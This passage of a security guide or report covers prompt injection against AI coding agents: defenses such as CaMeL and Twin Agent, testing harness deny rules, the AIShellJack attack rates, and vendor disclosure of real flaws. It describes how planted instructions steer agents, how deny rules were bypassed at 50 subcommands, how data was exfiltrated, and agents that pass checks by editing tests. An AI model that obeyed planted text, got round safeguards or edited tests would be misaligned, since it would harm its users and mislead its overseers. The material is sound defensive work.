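Other designs let an agent keep all three abilities but prevent untrusted text from steering it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. If the quarantined model writes a summary, for example, the privileged model receives only a label for it and can use that label to have the summary displayed.

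CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, corrects a flaw in this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model sees only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
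2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return a value in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value. The labels, called capabilities, record where the value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). The address came from the email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
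5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels. It lets the reminder go to a known address, and the user can be asked about an unknown one.

A planted sentence in the email can't add a step to the program, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. But with only the two models, the sentence could replace Bob's address with the attacker's, and the assistant would send the message there. The labels and the policy are meant to prevent this.

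CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Later tests support the security claim but show that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time against the undefended agent and never against CaMeL, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. They cite a completion rate of about 35% from the original paper and attribute their lower figure to giving the planner three attempts instead of ten.

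Both tests come from researchers presenting a rival design, but they still make it hard to accept the statement in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL keeps "comparable task performance". How much performance CaMeL loses depends on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss was modest for the strongest ones.

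CaMeL also uses more computing. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defense. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If a policy requires approval too often, users go back to the habit of approving everything.

The guarantee covers a single agent, but coding agents increasingly hand work to subagents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The first agent read the database and the second summarized the result, and neither changed its plan. But the second agent included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent private data to an outside address. Their fix passes untrusted data between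 agents through a separate channel. On their benchmark, the attack success rate was 12.9% for agents without CaMeL, 0.2% for agents protected individually, and zero with the fix.

### Why coding is hard for these designs

An agent can plan every step of sending a reminder in advance, but to fix a failing test it has to read the error, open the file named in the error, form a theory, try a change and read the next error. CaMeL's planner could write a step that opens that file, whichever it turns out to be, but it can't write the repair without seeing the code.

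The quarantined model could write the repair instead, but CaMeL would then have to treat the new code as untrusted, and running the tests would execute that code. The policy would have to allow this for the work to continue, which would remove much of the protection.

A planner can try to prepare for every possibility, but this can require far more output. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Over 17 tasks, the output grew from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, largely because the plans had to cover so many situations. A plan for debugging an unfamiliar program would probably have to cover even more.

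Researchers who work on these designs openly acknowledge that they trade generality for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 of these researchers, who say their patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction matters for coding agents because developers use them largely for their ability to attempt arbitrary tasks.

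According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), CaMeL's own evaluation used web and email agents, not coding agents. Hu and colleagues tested the strictest two-model design on coding work, allowing no communication from the quarantined model to the privileged one. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed none of the bugs, because the privileged model never learned what they were.

### Twin Agent, a successor tested on coding work

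Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, lets a little information through. An Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't run anything, while a Safe Agent runs commands and edits the code without access to the report. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's work so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters. A separate model blocks hints that look like injections. The design assumes that a successful injection against a recent model has to be long.

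A test of Twin Agent used GPT-5.2 on 232 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming problems. The bug reports contained added instructions to write or delete a file. An ordinary agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed the planted instruction 97% of the time, perhaps because the bug report was also its assignment. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and never followed the instruction. The difference in bugs fixed is about three, too few to show that the design improves an agent's work.

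An adaptive attack did better. The researchers took over the Explore Agent and made it send hints optimized by another program. Some of these hints passed the detector in 57 of the 232 cases. In 11 of those 57, the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action, for an overall attack success rate of 4.7%. When the researchers repeated the 11 cases five times each, none succeeded again. They conclude that success was partly a matter of chance, but an attacker could still keep trying on a project where anyone can file reports.

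With hints of this length, Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent. Longer hints helped it fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful. Unlike CaMeL, Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee.

The test also treated only the bug report as untrusted. The Safe Agent reads the repository and the output of its commands directly, so an instruction planted in a README, a package or an error message would reach it without passing through a hint. A team using Twin Agent for strangers' bug reports would still need a container and narrow credentials to limit the damage from injections in everything else the agent reads.

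## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A container or a deny rule protects a team only if it works in the version and configuration the team runs. Published tests can't show whether it does, because researchers use their own settings and often older software. A team can check its own installation by planting harmless instructions, forbidding a harmless command and recording what happens.

### What the model proposes and what the harness allows

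An injected shell command runs if the model proposes it and the harness allows it, so the model and the harness need separate tests. In the model test, the team plants an instruction in a file, gives the agent an ordinary task and watches whether the model follows the planted text. In the harness test, the team directly asks the agent to run a harmless command that a rule forbids. The model is unlikely to refuse a harmless command, so the test checks whether the harness blocks it.

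A good result on the model test can hide a broken harness. Suppose a model follows a planted instruction once in 100 runs, and the deny rule that should stop the resulting command never works. In 100 test runs, there is a 37% chance that the model never proposes the command, in which case the rule is never tested and the team records 100 passes. If the team later switches to a cheaper model that follows the instruction 20 times in 100, all 20 commands will run.

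Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents*, a guide from a company that makes testing tools, also treats model behavior and the harness boundary as separate kinds of failure. It adds a third kind, in which the agent makes the checks pass by editing or skipping tests. A team can catch this by comparing hashes of the test files before and after each run.

In Claude Code, a hook can show which part failed. Anthropic says that hooks run before the deny rules, so a hook that returns no decision can log every call the model proposes, including those the harness then refuses. The tester compares this log with a marker, a harmless trace that the command leaves if it runs.

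| Command in the log? | Marker present? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model didn't propose the command, so the run is no evidence about the harness |
| Yes | No | The model followed the instruction, and something stopped the command |
| Yes | Yes | The model and the harness both failed |
| No | Yes | The command ran another way, perhaps through a build script |

### Preparing a test

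The same preparation works for both tests:

1. Use a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the project and no real credentials.
2. Put fake credentials where the real ones would be, each with a unique value. If a value turns up in the agent's output or in an outgoing request, the agent has leaked it.
3. Choose a harmless marker action, such as creating an empty file with a name used only in that run.
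4. Record the version, model, permission mode, settings, plugins and tool servers.
5. Run two controls. Without the planted text, the marker should not appear. With the safeguards off and a direct request from the user, it should.
6. Repeat each test in a new session with a fresh copy of the project.

The disposable machine matters even before the test starts, because Datadog Security Labs found that trusting a repository in Codex or Claude Code could let the repository's code run before the user sent a first prompt. The second control matters because a command can fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. For example, if the tester misspells a program's name, every run looks like a pass.

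Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a public test of indirect injection for coding agents, also uses fake secrets, unique markers and file hashes. It detects code execution by searching the tool-call history for the marker. This history shows what the model tried to run, but a team testing its harness also needs evidence from the machine of what actually ran. CodeIPI can run with or without a defensive prompt, so a team can measure the prompt's effect.

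According to Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins*, the company's tool leaves out attack strategies that encode text, because encoding garbles the planted values its checks look for. An agent could likewise escape an exact-match check by encoding a fake password before sending it, so the team should also log outgoing connections.

Claude Code can produce much of the record. Anthropic says that when `claude -p` runs with streaming JSON output, an event near the start lists the model, tools, tool servers and plugins, and the final message lists the calls that Claude Code denied. Anthropic recommends the `--bare` option for getting the same result on every machine, but this option skips hooks, plugins and CLAUDE.md. A team that relies on a hook, or wants to know what a poisoned CLAUDE.md would do, therefore has to test without `--bare`.

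### Testing command rules at their limits

Adversa AI found that Claude Code stopped applying deny rules to commands with more than 50 subcommands, a flaw that short test commands would not have revealed. A boundary test therefore uses commands just below, at and just above each limit that the vendor has documented or researchers have reported.

The tester first installs a small program, called `marker-test` here, that only adds a line to a log in the project folder. The deny rule `Bash(marker-test *)` forbids running it, with or without arguments. The tester then asks Claude Code to run command lines that combine the program with commands that do nothing. The sandbox should be off so it can't stop a command the rule missed.

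| Line | Required result |
|---|---|
| `marker-test` alone | Denied |
| 49, 50 and 51 subcommands, with `marker-test` last | Denied |
| 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 characters, with `marker-test` last | Denied |
| 10,001 characters without `marker-test` | Prompt in Manual mode |

The last row is a control for Anthropic's 10,000-character limit and shows the effect of length alone. In the other rows, an approval prompt counts as a failure, even if the tester would choose "No".

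The tester should repeat the series in Manual mode, in auto mode and in a `claude -p` run. The non-interactive result is easy to misread, because Claude Code refuses the command whether the deny rule blocked it or was downgraded to a permission prompt.

A tester can tell these apart in two ways. The first is to supply `canUseTool`, a function that answers permission requests in a program built on Claude Code, and have it log and refuse every request. According to Anthropic, a call that matches a deny rule never reaches this function, so `marker-test` should never appear in the log if the rule works. The second is to repeat the series in `bypassPermissions` mode, where the marker will probably appear if the rule fails.

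A model may not reproduce a line of 10,001 characters exactly. It might shorten the line, split it in two or move the commands into a script. The tester should check the hook's log for what the model proposed and discard runs in which the line had the wrong length. Useful further tests would put `marker-test` at the start and middle of the line, and try a few short lines with pipes and `cd`, where Claude Code has also failed to enforce denials.

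Codex users can test their rules without running a model. According to OpenAI, `codex execpolicy check` applies a rule file to a command and reports the strictest decision and the rules that matched. A script can check hundreds of commands this way.

Tests of Codex should vary the complexity of the command instead of its length. A team should check whether its rule catches the forbidden command both in a chain of plain commands and in a script with a variable or a redirection. If the rule misses the command in the script, the team has to run that script in Codex itself to find out whether the sandbox or an approval prompt stops it. If neither does, the installation has failed the test.

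### AIShellJack, a large test of the model

The success rates of 41% to 84% for poisoned rule files in Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102 came from AIShellJack, a framework that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Your AI, My Shell*. They made 314 attack texts from a public library of test commands that security teams use to check antivirus and monitoring software. They removed words such as "adversary" that would have revealed the purpose, and presented each action as routine debugging work.

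For each text, AIShellJack prompted the editor to refactor one of five real codebases according to the poisoned rules, waited up to three minutes, and logged every command.

Both editors approved commands automatically during the test, and Copilot's list of denied commands was empty. AIShellJack therefore shows what a model will do when the harness doesn't intervene. Its rates don't measure how many commands a deny rule or an attentive person would have stopped.

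A program judged each attack by comparing the logged commands with the expected one. It counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected words appeared, or if any matching word went beyond routine setup. This is a loose standard, so two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The program had identified successes correctly 99.1% of the time. Of the successful attacks they checked, 89.6% had fully carried out the malicious action. If that share held for all successful attacks, counting only complete ones would lower the highest success rate from 84% to about 75%.

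The table gives average success rates over the five codebases for Cursor in its Auto setting, which chooses the model itself.

| Purpose of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 93.3% |
| Discovery (learning about the machine and its files) | 91.1% |
| Impact (such as deleting data) | 83.0% |
| Command and control | 80.0% |
| Collecting data | 77.0% |
| Execution | 75.3% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 71.5% |
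| Credential access | 68.2% |
| Evading defenses | 67.6% |
| Persistence (keeping access for later) | 62.7% |
| Sending data out | 55.6% |

The top and bottom rows are based on only three and nine attack texts, respectively, so their exact ranks mean little. Discovery had 56 attack texts, and its high rate is unsurprising because listing files and environment variables is also normal development work.

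Attack success rates for the same model differed between the two editors. On the TypeScript project, attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 75% in Cursor (the paper gives both 73.9% and 76.8%) and 41.1% in Copilot. A team should therefore test the combination of model and harness it uses instead of relying on a result for the model alone.

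Liu and colleagues also told Cursor to write the commands into a source file. In 277 of 314 tests, the file contained the malicious code. A test that logs only what the agent runs could miss this, so the tester should also compare the project's files before and after each test.

Much has changed since these versions. In their 2026 article, Liu and colleagues repeat the 2025 figures without a new test but list several later flaws and the versions affected. Cursor 1.7 and earlier versions had flaws in how they handled rule files and tool servers. Before version 2.0, a malicious website could cause commands to run without approval, and before 2.3, commands built into the shell could bypass Cursor's list of allowed commands. Model developers also say their models have become much harder to hijack. The rate for a current version of Cursor or Copilot is probably lower, but AIShellJack's results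 can't show how much lower.

### OpenClaw with and without an added defense

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested the OpenClaw agent on 47 harmful tasks with each of six models, first on its own and then with an added safeguard layer that checked every tool call. The layer compared commands with known dangerous patterns, tried to judge their intent and required human approval for anything of medium risk or above.

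| Model | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the layer. With DeepSeek, the layer stopped only one more of the 47 tasks. In both rounds, DeepSeek ran all three commands hidden by encoding, which suggests the layer's checks missed them.

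Some of the improvement may be due to chance. Shan and colleagues calculated the second column by adding newly blocked tasks to the first, but they didn't subtract tasks that a model refused in the first round and carried out in the second. Models' responses vary from run to run, and this method counts only the changes that make the layer look better. Running every task several times in each condition and comparing the two totals would have been fairer.

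The study is also weak evidence about indirect injection, because only one of the 47 tasks involved it. In that task, the agent had to summarize a file with planted instructions. Claude and Qwen refused the instructions in both rounds, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried them out in both. GPT's behavior changed between rounds.

Shan and colleagues report that the models blocked only 17% of attempts to escape the sandbox. The sandbox was a designated folder, and without the layer, the test logged shell commands that went outside it instead of blocking them. The figure therefore mostly shows how rarely models decline to leave a folder, and is little evidence of how well limits enforced by the operating system hold. They recommend containers or virtual machines. They left tests with real human approvers for later, so the results don't include the effect of people who approve without reading.

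### What a clean result rules out

If no attack succeeds in 100 runs, the true success rate could still be about 3%. With a success rate of *p* per run, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an attack fails in all 100 test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, 100 failures out of 100 would occur less than 5% of the time. When no run succeeds, 3 divided by the number of runs approximates the limit. The limit is 14% after 20 runs without a success, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 such runs. A single success in 100 runs raises the limit to about 4.7%.

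An upper limit of 3% may be acceptable for a developer who rarely reads outside text, but it is little reassurance for a pipeline job that any stranger can start repeatedly.

The calculation also depends on what the team repeats. Suppose it writes ten attack texts and runs each ten times, and every attack fails. The 3% limit applies to the average success rate of those ten texts. But if some texts always work and others never do, the team has sampled only ten cases. Even if it chose them at random, up to 26% of all such texts could work. For the same number of runs, a team usually learns more by testing many different texts than by repeating a few.

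Repeating a command helps even less in the harness test. A deny rule is ordinary code and should return the same result for the same command every time, so the tester learns more by varying the command. One forbidden command that runs is enough to show a fault, even if the harness blocked many others.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

The 3% limit covers only attacks like those in the test, and small changes in wording can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues took 20 of their data-collection attacks and kept the requested actions the same while changing the surrounding text or its position in the file. Of five versions, each tested 20 times, one never succeeded, one succeeded once, and three succeeded between 15 and 19 times.

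A team that tried only the weakest version would have calculated an upper limit of 14%, which would have been correct for that version. But an attacker who tried the others would have found one that worked 95% of the time. The adaptive attacks on published defenses exploited the same weakness with far more computing power.

A team can imitate this on a small scale by giving one person a fixed amount of time, perhaps two days, to revise the planted texts after reading the logs of failed attempts. The team should report how many versions that person tried and how long they spent. If none of the versions gets through, that is better evidence that the safeguards hold than a pass on a public test set, though an outsider with more patience or a better idea may still succeed.

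Attack texts that succeed are worth keeping for later tests. Once the team has fixed the problem, rerunning those texts mainly shows whether the fix still works. The team needs new texts to test whether the agent resists other attacks.

### When to repeat the tests

Test results go out of date with each new version. Freitag, a developer who blogs about Claude Code, found that version 1.0.85 revealed the contents of a blocked file through a command that compares files. When he tried again in version 2.0.22, Claude Code asked for permission first. This was an improvement, but a test that required Claude Code to deny access would still have failed.

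The harness test is quick and inexpensive enough to run automatically after every update and every change to a permission rule or hook. The model test takes longer and costs more, so a team might save it for a new model, a new tool server or a major release. A company that manages its developers' software can hold back an update until the harness test passes. This also delays any security fixes in the update, so the test should finish within hours.

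## Reporting and repairing a flaw

When a test shows that a forbidden command runs, a team can change its own settings the same day, but other users stay exposed until the vendor repairs the product. The usual way to get a repair is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and both publish the details once users can protect themselves.

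### From a failed test to an advisory

The finder takes the first three of these steps and the vendor takes the rest:

1. Reproduce the flaw in the latest version, on a disposable machine, with a harmless marker and as few changes to the default settings as possible.
2. Work out whether the model failed, the harness failed, or both did.
3. Report it through the vendor's private channel, with the version, model, permission mode, settings, number of attempts and number of successes. Propose a date for publication.
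4. Fix the flaw and search the code for other places with the same fault.
5. Obtain a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name.
6. Publish an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the fix.
7. Tell users how to check whether they were exposed and what to do besides updating.

The second step often determines how the vendor responds. If a finder reports only a long attack that begins with a planted README and ends with a stolen password, the vendor may reply that no model resists every injection and overlook a deny rule that failed during the attack. A separate report in which the user directly asks for the forbidden command shows clearly that the harness is at fault. The finder can also report the model's failure, with the attack texts and their success rate, which the model's developer can use in training.

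The search in step 4 matters because a product often has several routes to the same action. Anthropic's GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in pipeline jobs, has a tag mode that checks whether a human account started the job. GMO Flatt Security found that the GitHub Action's agent mode lacked this check, which let an attacker start jobs on untrusted text.

The table is an advisory for an invented agent whose deny rules failed on piped commands.

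| Part of the advisory | Content |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | 4.0 to 4.6, fixed in 4.7 |
| Who is exposed | Anyone who relies on a deny rule for a shell command |
| Effect | The agent asks for approval instead of refusing. In modes that skip prompts, the command runs |
| Until you update | Turn on the sandbox, or deny the whole shell tool |
| How to check | Forbid a harmless program, then ask the agent to run it with its output piped to another program. The agent must refuse |
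| After updating | Search session logs for the forbidden command. If it ran, replace every credential it could read |

The last row is easy to leave out, but a stolen key can still work after an update. An advisory that included the first row would have shown which version of Claude Code fixed the 50-subcommand flaw. That is still not clear from the public record.

### Why agents strain this process

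An agent can give different results when the same steps are repeated, but conventional disclosure assumes that a vendor who follows the finder's steps will see what the finder saw. rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* relays a November 2026 finding by Forever Security that a web page can save an instruction file to a user's Downloads folder without a click. Codex obeyed the file in over 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half.

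A vendor can use the formula for repeated attempts to work out how many independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time needs two runs, one that succeeds 50% of the time needs five, and one that succeeds 5% of the time needs 59. A vendor who stopped after three runs would miss that last attack 86% of the time. If a reporter writes only that an attack worked and leaves out its success rate, the vendor may therefore run it too few times and reply in good faith that it doesn't work.

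Confirming a fix has the same difficulty. If an attack used to work half the time and now fails ten times in a row, something has almost certainly changed. But if it used to work 5% of the time, it would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time even without a fix.

A patch can eliminate a flaw in the harness, but not a model's susceptibility to attack. Training a new model, changing the system prompt or adding a scan for suspicious text each lowers the attack success rate without bringing it to zero, so it would be false to call such a flaw "fixed in version 4.7". A more accurate notice would name the model and give the success rate before and after the change, along with the number and kind of attacks tried.

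The Downloads finding also shows that it can be hard to decide who is responsible for a flaw. The browser accepted the file, the harness treated it as guidance, and the model followed it, so each developer could argue that another should act. The most reliable repair is probably to stop the harness from loading instruction files from folders the user has never trusted.

### IDEsaster and other faults shared by many products

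Agents from different companies have similar designs, so a fault in one is often present in others. The security researcher Ari Marzouk collected more than 30 flaws over six months and released them in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaws affected Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among others. Marzouk said he was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI code editor he tested.

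The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editor. For example, many editors run helper programs named in a project's settings. That was reasonable when only developers edited the settings, but an attacker may be able to trick an agent into changing them. The Copilot flaw that let an agent turn off its own approval prompts also began with a write to a settings file. Microsoft patched that flaw four months before Marzouk published.

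Marzouk's 30-odd findings received 24 CVE numbers. Products with separate code need separate fixes, so the same weakness can produce several CVEs. The count is therefore a better measure of how many repairs vendors had to make than of how many different weaknesses he found. Several of the flaws have no CVE number, and a company that relies on CVE alerts could easily miss them.

The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a repository's Git configuration run commands in seven agents. Four were unpatched at publication. Also in 2026, the security firm Wiz found a fault, GhostApproval, in six products, and the vendors disagreed about whether it was a flaw.

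### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

GhostApproval let a malicious repository make an agent write outside the project folder. It relied on a symbolic link, a file name that leads to another file elsewhere on the computer. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although later versions of Claude Code resolve such links. ITPro found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

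Anthropic has a sensible reason for its position. Trusting a repository already lets its settings take effect, so a developer who trusts a malicious one is at risk with or without a symbolic link. If every harm that followed a user's mistake counted as a vulnerability, vendors would always have more vulnerabilities to fix.

Wiz has the better argument, because a user who approves an edit agrees to change the file named in the prompt. If the write goes through a link to a different file, the user hasn't meaningfully approved it, and only the harness can check where the link leads. A workable test for such cases is whether the user could have seen, when approving, what was about to happen.

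The table compares how five companies responded to reports of flaws in their coding agents. These responses are a better guide to what someone who reports a flaw can expect than the wording of a bug bounty page, though each reflects the details of one case.

| Company | Treated as a flaw | Declined or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Secrets exposed through its GitHub Action; plugin code that didn't match the reviewed version | GhostApproval; Rehberger's attack on auto mode |
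| OpenAI | The same plugin flaw; planted instructions passed between stages of its own pipeline | NVIDIA's package that rewrote AGENTS.md |
| Google | Restrictions that Gemini CLI failed to enforce; GhostApproval | A fix for the plugin flaw in Gemini CLI, which it has deprecated |
| GitHub | Keys leaked by Copilot Agent, after first dismissing the report | The plugin flaw, because GitHub rejects the branch names it needs |
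| Cursor | GhostApproval | None of these cases |

Vendors most often decline reports about a model's or classifier's judgment. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", with no fix, according to Adversa AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the AI Now Institute's attack on the classifiers in Claude Code and Codex fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies. When Google opened a reward program for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, the program covered attacks that make a product take unauthorized actions or leak data, but not jailbreaks.

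Vendors have a practical reason for these exclusions. An attacker can reword an injection without limit, so a company that paid for every version that worked would keep paying for a weakness it already admits to. But the exclusions also leave a finder whose report is out of scope with no assurance of a reply and little reason to wait before publishing.

Google's approach of judging a report by its consequences seems the most useful. An injection that makes an agent write a rude comment can go into the developer's training data, while one that leaks a credential under default settings deserves a security response, such as removing the credential, even if the failure was in the model.

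### The Black Hat findings

In late July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security began to disclose flaws in the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in August he presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference. He had tested each agent on its vendor's own GitHub repository with the default configuration. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) notes that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a user's settings. In each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that mark when taking a more powerful action.

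Anthropic's repair took several rounds. Its GitHub Action put commands through 23 checks, but the checks treated one Git option as harmless text, although Git would read it as the path of a program to run. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that the Action approved automatically. In the last round, he used the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to SC Media, the agent's requests to a repository there encoded the stolen data.

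*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 only after several patches. Meged told Help Net Security that the fixes weren't lazy and each closed the hole he had reported. But he said each patch also showed him where the boundary had moved, "which told us exactly where to look next."

In Gemini CLI, Google removed secrets from the environment it gave to a command, but the command could still read them from the process that started it. Google rated the finding 10.0, the highest score on CVSS, the standard severity scale. It then changed which projects and settings Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though the change could break existing jobs. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how a related attack on Google's GitHub Action could start from a public issue and gain editing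 rights over a whole Google Cloud project.

OpenAI's pipeline ran Codex twice in the same workspace. An attacker needed only a GitHub issue to get instructions into AGENTS.md during the first run, and the second run, which had more privileges, loaded that file as trusted guidance. OpenAI split the work into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. OpenAI had seen no significant added risk in NVIDIA's attack on the same kind of file, but in that case the attacker already had code running in the build.

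Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities have been patched, which may be true of the vendors' own products and repositories. But SC Media reports similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, and Underhill warns that their owners may still be at risk. A vendor's patch doesn't change a project's own workflow file, which sets the triggers, the permissions and the secrets the job receives. For instance, a project that follows version 1 of an Action receives new releases of the Action's code automatically, but the settings in its workflow file stay the same until a maintainer edits them.

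Vendors should treat a published sample workflow as part of the product. When they correct one, their advisory can quote the unsafe setting so that maintainers can search for it in their own files. GitHub could also search public repositories for the setting and notify the owners, but the notices would have to be accurate enough that maintainers didn't learn to ignore them.

Meged thinks bounties can hide a structural problem. Anthropic paid him in every round, which he calls "the right call", but he argues that paying for each bypass suggests that the vendor considers the matter closed. He prefers the title of Google's advisory, "Update to the Trust Model", because it identifies the underlying design. Novee sells automated security testing and benefits from the view that single patches aren't enough, but the successive bypasses support that view in this case. A vendor that receives a second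 report about the same boundary has good reason to review the design before releasing another patch.

### When to publish

The table gives the intervals for three earlier cases. The dates for "Comment and Control", Guan's attacks on three GitHub agents, come from VibeCodeHQ, a small blog.

| Flaw | Vendor informed | Vendor's action | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's issue job | January 1, 2026 | Removed on February 9 | February 9, 2026 |
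| Comment and Control: Anthropic | October 2025 | Bounty in November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Comment and Control: Google | By October 2025 | Resolved by November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Comment and Control: GitHub | February 2026 | Dismissed, then reopened; bounty in March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Plugin4Shell | June 2026 | Fixed in Claude Code and Codex; no fix for Copilot or Gemini CLI | September 2026 |

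An embargo, the agreed period of silence about a flaw, keeps a working attack from people who would not have found it themselves. It is most useful when a repair takes time and users can do nothing in the meantime, and less useful when others are likely to find the same flaw. In June, some weeks before Novee's disclosure, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's GitHub Action could expose secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content. GMO Flatt also found its own flaw in the same Action. Since at least three teams were examining the Action, it would be unwise to assume that no attackers were examining it too.

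Cline's case shows the limits of waiting for a vendor that doesn't answer. Khan tried to reach Cline for 39 days, and the company removed the job on the day he published. The signs of tampering he found in the cache date from before he published, so secrecy may not have protected Cline's users during those 39 days. The unauthorized release came eight days after he published and relied on a token that Cline believed it had already replaced. Nobody has established when the attacker obtained that token, so the release is weak evidence that publication did harm.

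Timing the release of a fix is harder when several products share the flaw. Suppose five vendors' products have the same flaw and one vendor, whose code is public, fixes it in the first week. Anyone who reads the change can try the attack on the other four products. The vendors can avoid this by agreeing on a common release date, but then all their users stay exposed until the slowest vendor is ready.

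A fixed deadline prevents that. Ninety days is common in the security industry, and AIR allowed roughly three months for Plugin4Shell. Copilot users still had no patch when AIR published, but the publication gave them a workaround they would otherwise have had no reason to use. A finder should shorten the deadline if attackers are already using the flaw, and can reasonably extend it if the vendor is making visible progress.

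A finder can publish a flaw without a working attack. Users can protect themselves if the report describes what the check missed, lists the affected versions and includes a harmless test. Other researchers will want more detail to verify the claim, and the finder can release it some weeks after the fix.

### Quiet fixes and clear advisories

None of the three companies in the Comment and Control case assigned a CVE or published an advisory, according to VibeCodeHQ. daily.dev gives the same account and lists bounties of $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub. Users had no public notice for about five months between Anthropic's payment and Guan's article. Guan warned that without an advisory "those users may never know they are vulnerable."

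An advisory may draw attackers to users who haven't updated, so a vendor has good reason to delay it for a few days while an automatic update spreads. But that is a weak reason never to publish one, because skilled attackers study patches, as Meged did. Without an advisory, users are the most likely to remain unaware of the flaw, particularly those who have pinned an old version or copied an old workflow. Users may also have to replace a leaked key, which they won't do if nobody tells them.

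A CVE helps because security scanners use CVE numbers to flag vulnerable software. But scanners match those numbers to product versions, so they may miss an unsafe workflow that runs a fully updated agent. The advisory for such a flaw has to describe the setting as well as the version. Anthropic did assign a CVE for Meged's findings in 2026, so its practice may be changing, but one case is little evidence of a policy.

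### Proposals for AI flaw reports

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It has three parts: a standard form for AI flaw reports with rules for researchers, disclosure programs with a wide scope and legal protection for good-faith testing, and a shared service that passes each report to every developer it may affect.

The last part would help most with coding agents. AIR had to contact four vendors about one flaw, and Wiz had to contact six. A shared service could send one report to all of them and set a common date. However, its collection of attacks on unpatched flaws would make it an attractive target, and someone would have to decide which companies may receive them.

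A standard form could record what ordinary vulnerability reports omit, such as the exact model, the number of attempts and successes, and whether the harness or the model failed. It would also let a finder submit a model weakness that a bounty program excludes, though it wouldn't require the vendor to act on the report.

### The EU's reporting duty

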